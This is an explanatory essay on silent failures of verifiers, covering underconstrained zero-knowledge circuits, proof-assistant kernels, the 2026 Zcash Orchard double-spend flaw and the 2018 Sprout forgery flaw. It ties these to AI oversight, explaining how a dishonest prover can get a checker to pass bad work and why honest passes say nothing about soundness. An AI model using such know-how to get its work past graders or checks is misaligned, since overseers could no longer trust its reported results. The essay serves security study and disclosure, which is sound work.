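# When the checker is wrong: silent failures of proof systems, circuit compilers and proof assistants, and what they mean for AI oversight

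## What a pass certifies, and why a wrong pass goes unnoticed

A verifier, or checker, is a program that examines a piece of evidence and returns pass or fail. Blockchains use verifiers to decide whether a payment is valid, and mathematicians use them to confirm long proofs. AI developers use them to grade a model's answers, to reward it for correct proofs in training, and to confirm which model produced an output. Checking usually takes less work than redoing the task, and anyone relying on the result has to trust the checker but not whoever produced the result. What happens when people accept an AI system's work because a checker wrongly passed it?

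Much of the public evidence comes from cryptography and formal mathematics, where researchers have found checkers that accepted false claims, or would have accepted them from anyone who knew of the fault.

### Provers, verifiers and certificates

A checker examines a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms*, by McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, uses the word for an easily checked proof that an ordinary program can return with its answer, showing that no bug has corrupted that particular answer. For instance, a program that reports that 91 is composite can also return the factors 7 and 13, which anyone can multiply.

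Sometimes the evidence has to stay secret. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of a public number N that someone presents as a valid key for digital signatures. The evidence is a pair of primes whose product is N, and publishing them would reveal the private key. A zero-knowledge proof is a certificate that shows that the prover knows such primes without revealing anything else about them. The prover is the person, program or AI system that produces a certificate and tries to get the verifier to accept it.

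A good verifier is complete and sound. *ZkpComRef 0.3*, ZKProof's community reference work, defines completeness as accepting a true claim when both sides follow the rules, and soundness as never accepting a false claim, even from a malicious prover. Cryptographers relax soundness slightly, as *SoK* (Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2024) does, by allowing a cheating prover to succeed with negligible probability, meaning a chance too small to matter in practice. A wrong pass is the acceptance of a certificate for a false claim. A silent failure is a fault that allows wrong passes without producing an error, alarm or other visible trace.

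Mathematicians write and check formal proofs in software called proof assistants, such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle. Here the certificate is the proof itself, spelled out as a tree of deductions, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each deduction follows. Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, used Lean to settle 22,028,942 questions about which algebraic laws imply which others. More than fifty people contributed, along with a good deal of automated software, and because the kernel checked the proofs, the organisers did not have to trust each contributor's reasoning. A soundness bug in a kernel would let someone obtain a certified proof of "False", from which every other statement follows. Bolan and colleagues call such bugs "rare but not entirely non-existent". They also point out that any kernel can only check a proof against a specification,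 the formal statement that the proof is supposed to establish, so if somebody writes the wrong statement, a correct proof of it does not establish what they intended.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a pass to mean what it is supposed to mean. It is often larger than it looks. In the Equational Theories Project, Lean checked 10,657 implications that hold and 586,925 that fail, and programs outside Lean extended those results to the remaining millions. Anyone who relies on the full table therefore relies on those programs as well as on Lean's kernel and the formal statements.

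### Two equations in arithmetic modulo 13

Most of the proof systems behind zero-knowledge applications cannot work on a program directly. *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (Kolozyan, Sorger and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers first have to express the computation as polynomial equations over a finite set of numbers. Each equation is a constraint, and together the constraints form a circuit. The values that the prover fills in, many of them secret, form the witness. The proof shows that the prover knows a witness satisfying every constraint. It does not show that the constraints describe the right computation, and most problems start with constraints that don't.

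A very small circuit shows how. Its numbers run from 0 to 12 and then wrap round to 0, so 10 + 5 = 2. Because 13 is prime, every number except 0 has a partner that multiplies with it to give 1. The partner of 3 is 9, because 3 × 9 = 27, which is 2 × 13 + 1. Real circuits do the same arithmetic with a much larger prime; the default in Circom, a widely used language for writing circuits, has 77 digits.

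Suppose that a review system counts the rule violations in a piece of work and calls the number $x$. The circuit should output $pass = 1$ only if $x$ is 0. Equations have no "if", so the developer asks the prover for a helper value $v$ and writes two constraints:

$$pass = 1 - x \cdot v$$

$$x \cdot pass = 0$$

Other constraints, omitted here, tie $x$ to the work under review, so the prover cannot simply lie about the count. The person relying on the proof sees only $pass$.

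With no violations, $x = 0$, so the first equation gives $pass = 1$ for any helper $v$, and the second equation holds. With three violations, the second equation becomes $3 \cdot pass = 0$. Modulo a prime, a product is 0 only if one of its factors is 0, so $pass$ must be 0. The first equation then requires $3v = 1$, which only $v = 9$ satisfies. The Circom documentation page *Basic Operators* uses the same two equations to test for zero. *Formal Verification of Zero-Knowledge Circuits* (2023) uses them to test whether two numbers are equal, with $x$ replaced by their difference.

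If the second equation is deleted, the honest software still computes $v = 9$ for three violations and still outputs 0. But a prover can supply $v = 0$, and the remaining equation then gives $pass = 1 - 3 \cdot 0 = 1$. The prover now has a valid certificate that work with three violations has none. Other choices of the helper $v$ give every other output from 0 to 12. Veridise's *Non-Deterministic Witness*, a page in the documentation of a bug-finding tool, removes the same equation from Circom's circuit and gets an output of 2 from a test that should only give 0 or 1.

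A circuit is underconstrained when its equations also admit values that the intended computation would never produce. In Circom, the operator `<--` computes a value, while `<==` computes it and also adds the matching constraint. In *Practical Security Analysis of Zero-Knowledge Proof Circuits*, Wen, Stephens and colleagues describe confusing the two as a common mistake. The program computes the right answer either way, but with `<--` alone, no constraint forces a dishonest prover to use that answer.

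Too many constraints cause the opposite fault. Adding $x \cdot v = 1$ to the two original equations leaves no helper value that satisfies all three when $x = 0$. Even a correct computation with that input cannot pass, so the circuit is no longer complete.

### Who notices the error

The developer will soon learn about the extra equation, because the first person to submit clean work gets a failure, knows the work is clean and complains. That complaint gives the developer an input that reproduces the fault. The missing equation prompts no such complaint, because honest users get correct answers and only the person who profits from the fault sees it at work.

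The certificate itself doesn't help an investigator much either. Wen and colleagues call attacks on these applications extremely hard to detect even after they have happened, because the attacker submits only a proof, which the application has already accepted as valid. A zero-knowledge proof also hides the values that would expose the cheating. Kolozyan and colleagues cite a flaw in Zcash, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency, that stayed hidden for years and could have allowed counterfeiting.

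Some wrong passes are discovered through their consequences. The same paper mentions an exploit that drained about $2.1 million from Aztec Connect, a private payment system, and people can notice missing money without the verifier's help. Such a discovery requires a separate record of whatever the pass was supposed to protect. Developers also try to change the incentive by paying for reports. One team received $50,000 for a single soundness bug and another received $70,000, but a bounty only works if an honest person finds the fault and the reward compares well with the profit from exploiting it.

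Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 vulnerabilities, of which 124 broke soundness, 14 broke completeness and three leaked secrets. These counts mainly reflect what specialists found when they went looking, because security audits supplied 101 of the reports and the researchers selected for serious flaws. Completeness faults that annoyed a user and disappeared in the next release had little chance of being included, so the counts don't show that developers make nine soundness mistakes for every completeness mistake.

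### How much a record of passes is worth

Operators often point to a long record of use as evidence that a system works. For soundness, a record of honest use is no evidence at all, and a short calculation shows why. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the checker is sound and $U$ the hypothesis that it is unsound, and suppose that honest provers submit $n$ true claims. If the checker is complete, all of them pass under either hypothesis. Bayes' rule then gives

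$$\frac{P(S \mid n \text{ passes})}{P(U \mid n \text{ passes})} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{P(n \text{ passes} \mid S)}{P(n \text{ passes} \mid U)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(U)} \times \frac{1}{1}.$$

Someone who put the odds that a checker is sound at four to one before launch should still give the same odds after a million honest passes. Those passes are good evidence of completeness, which may be why people also take them as evidence of soundness.

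The result depends on the submissions being good. Suppose an operator expects one submission in twenty to be bad and then sees a hundred passes in a row. A sound checker would produce that record with probability $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6 percent, while a checker that accepts everything would always produce it. The record is therefore evidence against the checker, unless the operator overestimated the share of bad submissions.

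A tester can learn about soundness only by submitting something false. If an unsound checker would accept a given false submission with probability $q$, then $m$ rejections in a row multiply the odds of soundness by $1/(1-q)^m$. How much the tester learns therefore depends on $q$. In the modulo-13 circuit with $x = 3$, only one of the 169 possible pairs of values for $v$ and $pass$ is correct. The intact circuit rejects all 168 wrong pairs, but the damaged one accepts 12 of them, or one in fourteen. Fifty rejections of random wrong pairs would therefore raise the odds of soundness about fortyfold. With Circom's 77-digit prime, the same damaged circuit accepts roughly one wrong pair in $2 \times 10^{76}$, so random testing would almost certainly never find the flaw.

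*Lie to Me* (Watzinger, Wüstholz and colleagues, 2026) gets round this by building false witnesses out of true ones. The tool runs a program on two inputs that lead to different outputs, then combines the input of one run with the output of the other and mixes their intermediate values. The result must be false, since a fixed input has only one correct output, but it keeps enough of an honest witness's structure to satisfy the constraints unrelated to the fault. In the small circuit, the honest run with three violations has $v = 9$ and $pass = 0$, and the honest run with none can have $v = 0$ and $pass = 1$. Combining the first run's input with the rest of the second run gives the wrong pass described above. The intact circuit rejects it because $3 \cdot 1$ is not 0.

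The tool found 13 bugs across four systems that turn source programs into circuits, and seven of the bugs affected soundness. Watzinger and colleagues then ran an older method, which uses only valid runs, with the same testing budget. It was still effective at finding completeness bugs, but it found none of the soundness bugs that the false witnesses had exposed.

Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis (2025), in *Arguzz*, had reached a similar result with zkVMs, systems that prove that an ordinary program ran correctly on a simulated processor. They altered the prover to make deliberate errors and left the verifier unchanged. The verifier of RISC Zero, a zkVM that was already in production and had been through security audits, accepted a proof that 7 divided by 5 leaves remainder 0. An honest run of that program always gives the correct remainder, 2. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge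 Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) likewise explains that comparing a zkVM's results with those of a reference processor does not reveal a missing constraint, because the results still match. Its testing tool looks for a second witness that the constraints also accept, and reports a fault only after the unmodified verifier has accepted a complete proof built on that witness.

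Such tests cannot detect a hole that lets through only kinds of falsehood the tester doesn't try. For that hole, $q$ is 0 in every trial, so the rejections provide no more evidence about it than honest passes do.

### Where the fault can sit

A missing equation is only one cause of a wrong pass. The review circuit could be perfect on paper and still certify bad work, because errors can enter at several other points between the intention and the answer.

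| Layer | How three violations, or some other bad work, could still pass |
|---|---|
| Specification | The rules leave out a kind of violation, so bad work has $x = 0$ |
| Encoding as equations | The developer omits the second constraint, or 13 violations wrap round to 0 |
| Compiler | The source code contains both constraints, but the compiler drops one while optimising |
| Setup parameters | The public parameters allow forged proofs, whatever the equations |
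| Verifier code | The verifier skips a check or fails to tie the proof to the whole claim |
| Software and hardware beneath | A faulty arithmetic library or processor computes $3 \cdot 1$ as 0 |

Two of these rows involve techniques that the small example did not need. Many proof systems depend on a trusted setup, a one-time procedure that generates the public parameters from secret random numbers. The participants must then destroy those secret numbers. Many systems also depend on the Fiat-Shamir transform, which replaces the verifier's random questions with a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the exchange so far.

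The encoding row contains two different kinds of mistake. A missing constraint lets the prover choose among several outputs for the same input. When 13 violations wrap round to 0, the equations force $pass = 1$, which is wrong. Kolozyan and colleagues find that most bug-finding tools search for the first kind and are weaker on circuits that force a wrong output.

Like a circuit compiler, Lean translates what people write into a simpler internal language, but its kernel then checks the translated proof, so an error in producing the proof leads to a rejection. A circuit compiler produces the equations that the verifier uses. If it drops one, the verifier has nothing to compare the result with, so the whole compiler is part of the trusted base. Chaliasos and colleagues warn that a defect in the compiler or the verifier can make a circuit insecure even if someone has formally proved it correct.

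Their collection shows roughly where people have found faults so far. Of its 141 vulnerabilities, 99 were in circuits, six in compilers and the software that generates witnesses, and 23 in the proof system's own code, including 16 in verifiers and one in a setup. The other 13 were in applications that used a proof system carelessly, for example by passing it unchecked data. The count for compilers is probably low partly because of where people looked, since none of those six reports came from an audit, and Watzinger and colleagues later found 13 bugs by testing four toolchains directly. The high count for circuits is harder to explain this way. Of the 99 circuit faults, 95 were cases of underconstraint.

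## Zcash Orchard, 2022 to 2026: one missing constraint

The cryptocurrency Zcash lets people keep coins in shielded pools, where they can pay each other without revealing the sender, the recipient or the amount. One of these pools, Orchard, opened on 31 May 2022. For the next four years, the circuit used to check Orchard payments lacked one constraint, and anyone who discovered this could have spent the same coins repeatedly. Nobody had noticed the flaw when Chaliasos and colleagues were counting underconstrained circuits.

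### One note, one nullifier

Coins in Orchard are notes. Each note records an amount and locks it to the recipient's address. The blockchain stores only a commitment to the note, which hides the note's contents and prevents anyone from changing them later. To spend a note, the user's wallet, as the prover, builds a zero-knowledge proof that the user owns a valid note and that the amounts balance. The network's computers, called nodes, are the verifiers.

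Bitcoin's records are public, so everyone can see when somebody tries to spend a coin twice. Orchard hides which note a payment uses, so the spender publishes a nullifier, a tag that the wallet computes from the note and one of the owner's secret keys. Nodes keep a list of every published nullifier and reject any payment that repeats one. This prevents double-spending only if each note has exactly one possible nullifier. Nodes don't have access to the note, so they rely on the circuit to enforce that condition.

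BlockSec's *Zcash Orchard Soundness Bug Analysis* (2026) explains how the circuit was supposed to guarantee this. A wallet computes a viewing key, $ivk$, from two other keys and a random value. One of the two is the nullifier key $nk$, which goes into every nullifier. The other, $ak$, is the public half of the key that authorises payments. Changing either one changes the viewing key. The viewing key in turn determines the address:

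$$pk_d = [ivk]\,g_d$$

Here $g_d$ and $pk_d$ are points on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding any two of them to get a third. The right-hand side is $ivk$ copies of $g_d$ added together, an operation called scalar multiplication, with $g_d$ as its base point. The note is locked to its address, which fixes both points, so a spender who has to satisfy the equation can use only the note's own viewing key. That viewing key comes from only one nullifier key, which gives the note only one nullifier.

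### Where the chain broke

A viewing key is too large a number for any wallet to compute $[ivk]\,g_d$ by adding one copy of $g_d$ at a time. The usual shortcut is to double and add. To compute $13P$, for example, a wallet doubles the point $P$ and adds $P$ to get $3P$, doubles that to get $6P$, then doubles again and adds $P$. The wallet adds the base point, here $P$, at several steps, and a circuit has to force the prover to use the correct base point at each one.

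Orchard's circuit, written with the Halo2 software library, did this in three stages. The long middle stage used faster addition formulas that failed in a few special cases. According to OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), the security advisory on the flaw, that shortcut was safe in principle. The mistake was that the code wrote the base point into the middle stage with `assign_advice()`, which fills in a value supplied by the prover and adds no constraint, much like `<--` in Circom. `copy_advice()` would have filled in the same value and also required it to equal the real base point.

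One constraint made the prover use the same base point throughout the middle stage, but nothing required that point to be $g_d$. In the small example, suppose the first addition is the middle stage and the prover adds a point $B$ there. The running total is then $2P + B$, the next doubling gives $4P + 2B$, and the last step gives $9P + 4B$. In an honest wallet $B$ is $P$, so the answer is still $13P$. With any other $B$ the answer is wrong, but the circuit still accepts it. *Orchard Vulnerability Successfully Remediated* (2026), the developers' account of the repair, gives the faulty output in the same form, as some copies of the true base plus some copies of a point the prover chose.

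If an address requires that 3 times the key equals 24, only the key 8 fits. Someone who can also replace the 3 can make 4, 6 or 12 fit as well. In the same way, a dishonest spender could pass Orchard's address check with a viewing key that didn't belong to the note. They could therefore start from a wrong nullifier key, which would give the note a different nullifier. The nodes would look up this nullifier, find that it was new and accept the payment. By using a different wrong key each time, the owner could spend the same note repeatedly. The rest of the circuit worked as designed. It derived the viewing key correctly from the wrong nullifier key, and the address check was the only step that should have exposed the mismatch.

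The same gap allowed theft, because the viewing key also depends on $ak$. A thief who knew the contents of someone else's note could have substituted their own key and signed for the note. OSV's advisory suggests they might have learned the contents by breaking into a software wallet linked to a hardware device. People buy such devices so that a compromised computer can't spend their money, and the flaw would have removed that protection.

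The repair copies the real base point into the first step of the middle stage, and the existing constraint carries it through the remaining steps. This tiny change altered the circuit's verification key, the public parameters that every node uses to check Orchard proofs, so all the nodes had to switch to the new key together.

### Discovery, repair and disclosure

Shielded Labs, an organisation that supports Zcash, hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for flaws of this kind. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May. *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* (Wilcox, McGee and Hornby, 2026) reports that Hornby used the model for a narrowly targeted review of the Orchard circuit and found the flaw on 29 May. With the model's help, Hornby then wrote a working exploit and used it to create counterfeit coins on a private test network.

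Hornby reported the flaw shortly before midnight to the Zcash Open Development Lab (ZODL), whose engineers confirmed it within hours. They began with a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules, that rejected every Orchard transaction. Publishing a corrected circuit first might have let someone find the flaw by comparing the new circuit with the old one while nodes were still accepting the old proofs. ZODL started contacting miners and exchanges privately on 31 May. The first attempt to activate the soft fork failed, and a second patch took effect late on 1 June, US time. About 24 hours later, just after midnight on 3 June, a second upgrade brought in the corrected circuit and reopened Orchard.

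ZODL's account of the repair reported no evidence of exploitation and no detected effect on the total supply of ZEC, Zcash's coin. In a post on 4 June, Wilcox and colleagues added as context that an attacker could have created unlimited counterfeit ZEC inside Orchard, and that no cryptographic method could establish whether anyone had. The Block's *Security researcher finds Zcash vulnerability allowing 'unlimited' counterfeit minting* (2026) reports that ZEC's price fell 31 percent in 24 hours, to $409.64, with much of the fall coming within five hours of the post. BlockSec puts the eventual fall at more than 40 percent. A few days later, The Block's *ZEC rebounds 42% as ZODL founder details two-step emergency upgrade* reported a partial recovery. The circuit was already fixed when the price fell, so traders were presumably reacting to the possibility that someone had counterfeited ZEC before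 the fix.

### Why nobody found it earlier

An honest wallet always filled in the correct base point, so its proofs were valid, its nullifiers were correct, and every test that used honest software passed. When a programmer passes a value to a function in Halo2, the value only helps the honest wallet fill in its witness, unless the function also copies it into the circuit and constrains it. zkSecurity (2026), a firm that audited the repaired code in June, calls this a general trap for people who build circuits with Halo2, because it is natural to assume that the circuit will enforce the value.

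The same firm found another gap of this type in the library. A programmer can pass what looks like one secret number to two multiplications and expect both to use it, but in the firm's test, the circuit accepted a proof in which one multiplication used 5 and the other used 11. Orchard doesn't rely on the two numbers being equal, so its users were in no danger, and the one-week audit found no flaw affecting the deployed pool. Still, the second gap suggests that the Orchard mistake came at least partly from the way the library works, not just from one programmer's slip.

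Reading the code carefully wasn't enough either. QuillAudits' *Zcash Orchard Bug and Formal Verification* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells security audits, points out that each part looks right on its own. The double-and-add method is correct, and so is the constraint that keeps the base point the same from step to step. A reviewer would have had to trace that point back through the whole circuit to discover that it wasn't attached to anything. The existing constraint may even have reassured people, since a quick reader could mistake "the base point never changes" for "the base point is correct". QuillAudits also argues that fuzzing (testing with large numbers of generated inputs) doesn't help. That is true of fuzzers that generate valid transactions, but not of tools that try false witnesses, as *Lie to Me* did.

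Auditors had also used AI to check this code. Least Authority's *AI-Assisted Security Auditing in the Zcash Ecosystem* describes a seven-week audit of five Zcash repositories, including those for Orchard and Halo2. The auditors spent two to three weeks collecting possible flaws with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, then three weeks checking them and writing reports. They confirmed 11 issues in the Orchard repository and two in Halo2, and sent their final reports on 29 May, the day of Hornby's discovery. The published summary gives only the number of issues in these repositories, so it doesn't show whether the missing constraint was among them. But the advisory credits Hornby alone with finding it, and BlockSec reports that earlier audits with older models had missed it.

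The new model's contribution to the discovery is hard to determine. Hornby knew Zcash well, had built custom tools for the audit and pointed the model at one circuit, while Least Authority's agents began with broad searches of whole repositories. According to QuillAudits, Opus 4.8 itself missed the bug in three out of four broader runs and found it when directed at the scalar multiplication code. This is a second-hand report of very few runs, but if it is right, the narrow target helped a great deal. Measuring how much the new model added would require giving an older model the same narrow task.

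BlockSec concludes that neither the expert nor the AI would have been sufficient alone. The one successful broad run makes copycat searches by less expert people seem more promising than that conclusion implies. If each broad run had an independent one-in-four chance of finding the flaw, ten runs would find it about 94 percent of the time, although someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the false alarms. Least Authority's auditors had to reject a significant number of false alarms.

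### Did anyone use it?

A double-spend in Orchard would have looked like any other payment. The attacker would only have had to change private values, which the zero-knowledge proof conceals, and the resulting nullifier would have been indistinguishable from one from a legitimate payment. Investigators could search for the suspicious patterns mentioned in OSV's advisory, such as users repeatedly duplicating and then combining their notes, but the results would be inconclusive because ordinary private payments vary so much. The repair stops new double-spends but doesn't identify notes that earlier ones may have created.

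The lack of evidence of exploitation is therefore only weak reassurance. A careful attacker who kept the counterfeit coins inside Orchard would have left no evidence, so we would expect to find none whether or not such an attack happened. Theft would be easier to notice, because the owner of a stolen note would eventually find that they couldn't spend it, but they might not be able to tell whether the thief had used the flaw or obtained their spending key.

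Wilcox and colleagues nevertheless think it unlikely that anyone exploited the flaw earlier. They argue that many of the world's best cryptographers had missed it for years, that Hornby was trying to find such flaws before attackers did, and that the developers closed the hole within days.

The long period of scrutiny is some evidence that no attacker found the flaw. If many capable people examined the circuit and missed it, an attacker probably had poor odds of finding it too. But the public record would look the same if someone had found the flaw in 2023 and kept quiet, and such a person would have had a strong motive to look. Galaxy, an investment firm, reports that Orchard still held about 3.29 million ZEC on 30 July 2026, worth roughly $1.35 billion at the price on the evening of 4 June.

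The other two arguments cover very little of the period. Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May and the soft fork took effect on 1 June, so the argument that Hornby found the bug before other users of the model could covers about four days out of four years. Wilcox and colleagues also write that Hornby's AI tools were "available only to white-hat security researchers", meaning researchers who look for flaws to get them fixed. But *Anthropic Opus 4.8 Leaps Forward* lists the model as available to paying Claude subscribers and through Anthropic's programming interface. The phrase may refer to some special form of access, but their post doesn't explain it.

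Wilcox and colleagues' conclusion could easily be right, but it depends almost entirely on a judgement about how hard the flaw was for unknown people to find before 2026. They themselves tell users not to rely on the conclusion, and propose checking the supply of coins instead.

### What the turnstile counts

Zcash has a safeguard, called the turnstile, that doesn't depend on Orchard's circuit. Nodes keep a running total of the coins in each pool and reject any transfer that would take out more than has gone in. They have enforced this rule since May 2019. *Several Zcash Vulnerabilities Successfully Remediated* (Jayu, Hopwood and colleagues, 2026) compares turnstiles to blast doors because they confine the damage from a counterfeiting bug to one pool.

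Suppose users have put 100 coins into a pool, and 10 of those coins belong to an attacker. The attacker spends their 10-coin note three times to get notes worth 30 coins, then withdraws all 30. The turnstile allows this because 30 is less than 100, and the recorded balance falls to 70. The other users still hold notes for their 90 coins. The turnstile only starts blocking withdrawals after they have taken out 70, so they can't withdraw the last 20.

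Nobody outside the pool has lost anything, and the total supply of usable coins is unchanged. Whichever honest users leave last bear the loss, possibly years after the attack. BlockSec notes that an attacker could take out small amounts over a long period without reaching the limit. The turnstile also can't detect theft, because a stolen coin changes hands without affecting the total.

The Defiant's *Shielded Labs Proposes New Zcash Upgrade to Prove ZEC Supply* reports that, after the repair, the Zcash Foundation said the turnstile had confirmed that the total supply was intact. In the example, the turnstile would have confirmed the same thing right after the attacker withdrew the 30 coins. The statement was correct about the total, but it didn't establish whether the notes inside Orchard added up to more than the pool's recorded balance.

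The turnstile also had a silent fault. From August 2024, receiving a second copy of a block's header could make zcashd, one of Zcash's two node programs, erase its record of the pool balances. When a balance was missing, zcashd skipped the turnstile check. Nodes routinely receive duplicate headers from their neighbours, so this could happen without an attacker. The security researcher Alex "Scalar" Sol reported the fault in April 2026, and the developers released a fix on 17 April.

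Jayu and colleagues stressed that this fault could help someone steal funds only in combination with a separate counterfeiting bug. Orchard contained one at the time, and Hornby found it six weeks later. Even so, an attacker who combined the two would probably have been noticed, because Zebra, the other node program, did not have the turnstile fault and would have rejected any block that overdrew a pool. Newly synchronised zcashd nodes would have done the same. The network would have split visibly in two, which never happened. For about twenty months, the limit on Orchard's losses therefore depended partly on a second team having written its own software.

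Zcash's longer-term response is a new pool called Ironwood. Developers have also verified its circuit with a machine-checked proof. The upgrade seals Orchard, so owners who want to keep using their coins have to move them out through the turnstile. By 30 July, around 410,000 ZEC had reached Ironwood, according to Galaxy. ZODL's *When will the migration to Ironwood be complete?* explains that the supply check doesn't depend on everyone moving their coins, because the turnstile enforces the limit from the start.

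That is right about the total, but it doesn't guarantee that every remaining owner can withdraw their coins. A commenter on Wilcox and colleagues' post pointed out that a fast attacker could move counterfeit coins out before others moved real ones. The turnstile only counts coins, so it would let the attacker through.

On 8 June, before the new pool opened, the security writer Bruce Schneier concluded in *Critical Zcash Vulnerability Found and Fixed* (2026) that there was no way of knowing whether anyone had used the flaw. A reader, Fidel Ramos, replied that the planned upgrade would let anyone prove that the flaw had not been exploited. Schneier has the stronger argument about the past. If honest owners eventually find that they cannot withdraw their coins, that will be strong evidence of counterfeiting. If every owner who tries can withdraw, that will be weaker evidence against it, because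 some real coins will never leave Orchard after their owners lose the keys, and a counterfeiter could have withdrawn the same number without depriving anyone. According to MetaTrader's *Zcash Founder Says Ironwood Will Verify ZEC Supply On Day One*, Wilcox has since described a more modest aim, which is mainly to let users verify the current supply and only secondarily to establish whether anyone ever counterfeited coins in Orchard.

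### How common this kind of bug is

The survey by Chaliasos and colleagues gives some idea of how ordinary the Orchard mistake was. It covers 141 vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2024 in SNARKs, a family of short proofs that nodes or other verifiers can check quickly. The researchers read 107 security audit reports, 75 of which contained faults specific to SNARKs, and kept the critical and high-impact faults. They added 16 public disclosures and 24 entries from the bug trackers of popular projects.

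They sorted the 99 circuit faults by root cause:

| Root cause | Faults |
|---|---|
| The developer translated the program's logic into the wrong constraints | 34 |
| A reusable circuit did not constrain its inputs | 25 |
| The code assigned a value but did not constrain it | 14 |
| The developer reused a circuit in a setting where it was unsafe | 9 |
| Numbers wrapped round unexpectedly | 8 |
| The design of the circuit or protocol was wrong | 4 |
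| Other causes | 5 |

The Orchard flaw and the flaw in the modulo-13 circuit both belong with the 14 faults in the third row. So by 2024, auditors already had a name for this mistake and more than a dozen examples of it.

The survey examined both Zcash and Halo2 but didn't find this flaw, which was live in both during the last two years the survey covered. Subtle omissions deep inside a trusted library could therefore be considerably more common than the table suggests.

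The counts are also out of date. In 2024, the researchers knew of no publicly disclosed malicious attack on a SNARK system, but the theft from Aztec Connect has since changed that. QuillAudits more recently reported that over 80 percent of findings in published circuit audits come from the circuit layer, but it doesn't identify the audits it counted. The researchers also deliberately excluded flaws in the ceremonies that generate a trusted setup from their survey.

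## Zcash, 2018: setup data that allowed forged proofs

Orchard was the first Zcash pool that needed no trusted setup, according to Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026). The original pool, Sprout, opened with the currency in October 2016 and relied on a trusted setup. Sprout also had a counterfeiting flaw, caused by extra data that the setup produced rather than by a missing constraint.

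### Making parameters from secrets that nobody keeps

Making or checking a proof in a system like Sprout's requires a set of public parameters. *Security considerations of zk-SNARK parameter multi-party computation*, by NCC Group, a security company that audited part of a later Zcash setup, warns that corrupt parameters completely invalidate the system's security, whether an attacker or a programming error corrupted them.

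The parameters encode secret numbers in a way that hides them. Suppose someone picks the secret number $s = 5$ and publishes $2^5$ modulo 13, which is 6. With numbers this small, anyone can find $s$ by trying every possibility, but nobody knows a practical way to do so with the elliptic curves that real systems use. Anyone can still calculate with $s$ without learning it. For example, cubing 6 and doubling the result gives 3 modulo 13, which is $2^{3s+1}$ modulo 13, the encoding of $3s + 1$.

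A prover uses the parameters in the same way. The software turns the circuit into polynomials, and the prover shows that these satisfy a certain equation at the secret point $s$. If the claim is false, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, which can agree at only a few points. A prover who doesn't know $s$ has almost no chance of making them agree there, but one who knows $s$ could choose polynomials that do. Whoever creates the parameters therefore has to destroy the secret numbers, which cryptographers call toxic waste.

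A ceremony spreads this responsibility over several people. If a second participant picks the secret number 7 and raises the published 6 to that power, the result modulo 13 is 7, the same as $2^{35}$ modulo 13. The combined secret is now 5 × 7 = 35, and neither participant knows it. If the first participant sells the 5, the buyer still lacks the 7. The combined secret therefore stays unknown as long as one participant destroys their number, even if all the others cheat. Developers can also leave a setup unfinished, as those of Veil Cash and FoomCash did.

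Six people took part in Sprout's ceremony. Sophos' *Zcash fixed a flaw that permitted unlimited counterfeiting* (2019) describes how the team removed the wireless and network chips from brand-new computers, wrote the public results to DVDs and then destroyed the computers. The company behind Zcash, then usually known as the Zcash Company, published a transcript of the ceremony's public data.

### Who has to believe what

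A participant who destroyed their own number doesn't need to trust the other five, but everyone else who accepts Sprout coins has to believe that at least one of the six destroyed theirs. No transcript can prove this, since all six could have pooled their numbers in private.

The transcript serves the narrower purpose of linking the final parameters to six published hashes. Each participant had publicly posted a hash of their contribution, as someone who had consulted the company's cryptographers explained in *Transcript from Sprout MPC Restored*, a late-2018 thread on the Zcash forum. Without the transcript, an intruder on a company laptop could have substituted parameters whose secrets they knew, and outsiders could not have checked for this.

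People who only want privacy need to trust the setup much less. The cryptographer Georg Fuchsbauer proved, under a plausible assumption, that several of these proof systems hide the witness even if the parameters were chosen maliciously, or can do so after a modification that adds little overhead. A dishonest ceremony would therefore have threatened the value of Sprout's coins but not the secrecy of its payments.

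Coin holders also had to believe that it was safe to publish everything the ceremony's formulas produced, and here they were wrong.

### The surplus elements

Sprout used a proof system called BCTV14, named after its designers (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa, Tromer and Virza) and the year 2014. They adapted it from an earlier system called Pinocchio.

In both systems, the verifier calculates one part of the equation from the public claim, which for a Sprout payment included the nullifiers and any amount entering or leaving the pool. The prover supplies another part, built from the secret witness. The verifier must check that the prover's part contains nothing that belongs to the claim. For this check, the setup publishes a partner for each parameter that the prover may use, disguised with another secret number. A prover who uses a parameter without its partner fails the check.

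The partners for the claim's own parameters must therefore stay unpublished. The BCTV14 paper listed them among the public parameters anyway, and Sprout's ceremony produced them. The entry in the US government's vulnerability database, *CVE-2019-7167 Detail* (NVD, 2019), calls them "bypass elements" because a cheating prover could use them to get past the consistency check and turn a proof of one statement into a seemingly valid proof of another. Gabizon (2019) explains in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* that a forger with a valid proof of some public claim could make one for any public claim. In Zcash, a forger could have used this to create unlimited counterfeit coins.

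*The infinite inflation glitch*, a later account on a cryptography research forum, notes that honest software did not use these elements to create or verify proofs, and that some implementations escaped the flaw because they left them out. The omission looked like just a way to save storage.

The ceremony could not have prevented this. It protected Sprout against participants who kept their secrets and against anyone who tampered with the calculation, but forgery was possible even if every participant was honest and no secret leaked. The surplus elements were correct results of the agreed formulas, so someone who checked the whole transcript would have found no errors. Adding more participants would not have helped, because they would have produced the same kind of elements from a different secret.

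### A lemma without a proof

BCTV14 had already been corrected once. Pinocchio's verifier uses the public inputs in three calculations, and BCTV14's verifier used them in only one to save time. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, pointed out that this change appeared only in a technical report, not in the peer-reviewed paper. The lemma given to justify it had no proof and was false.

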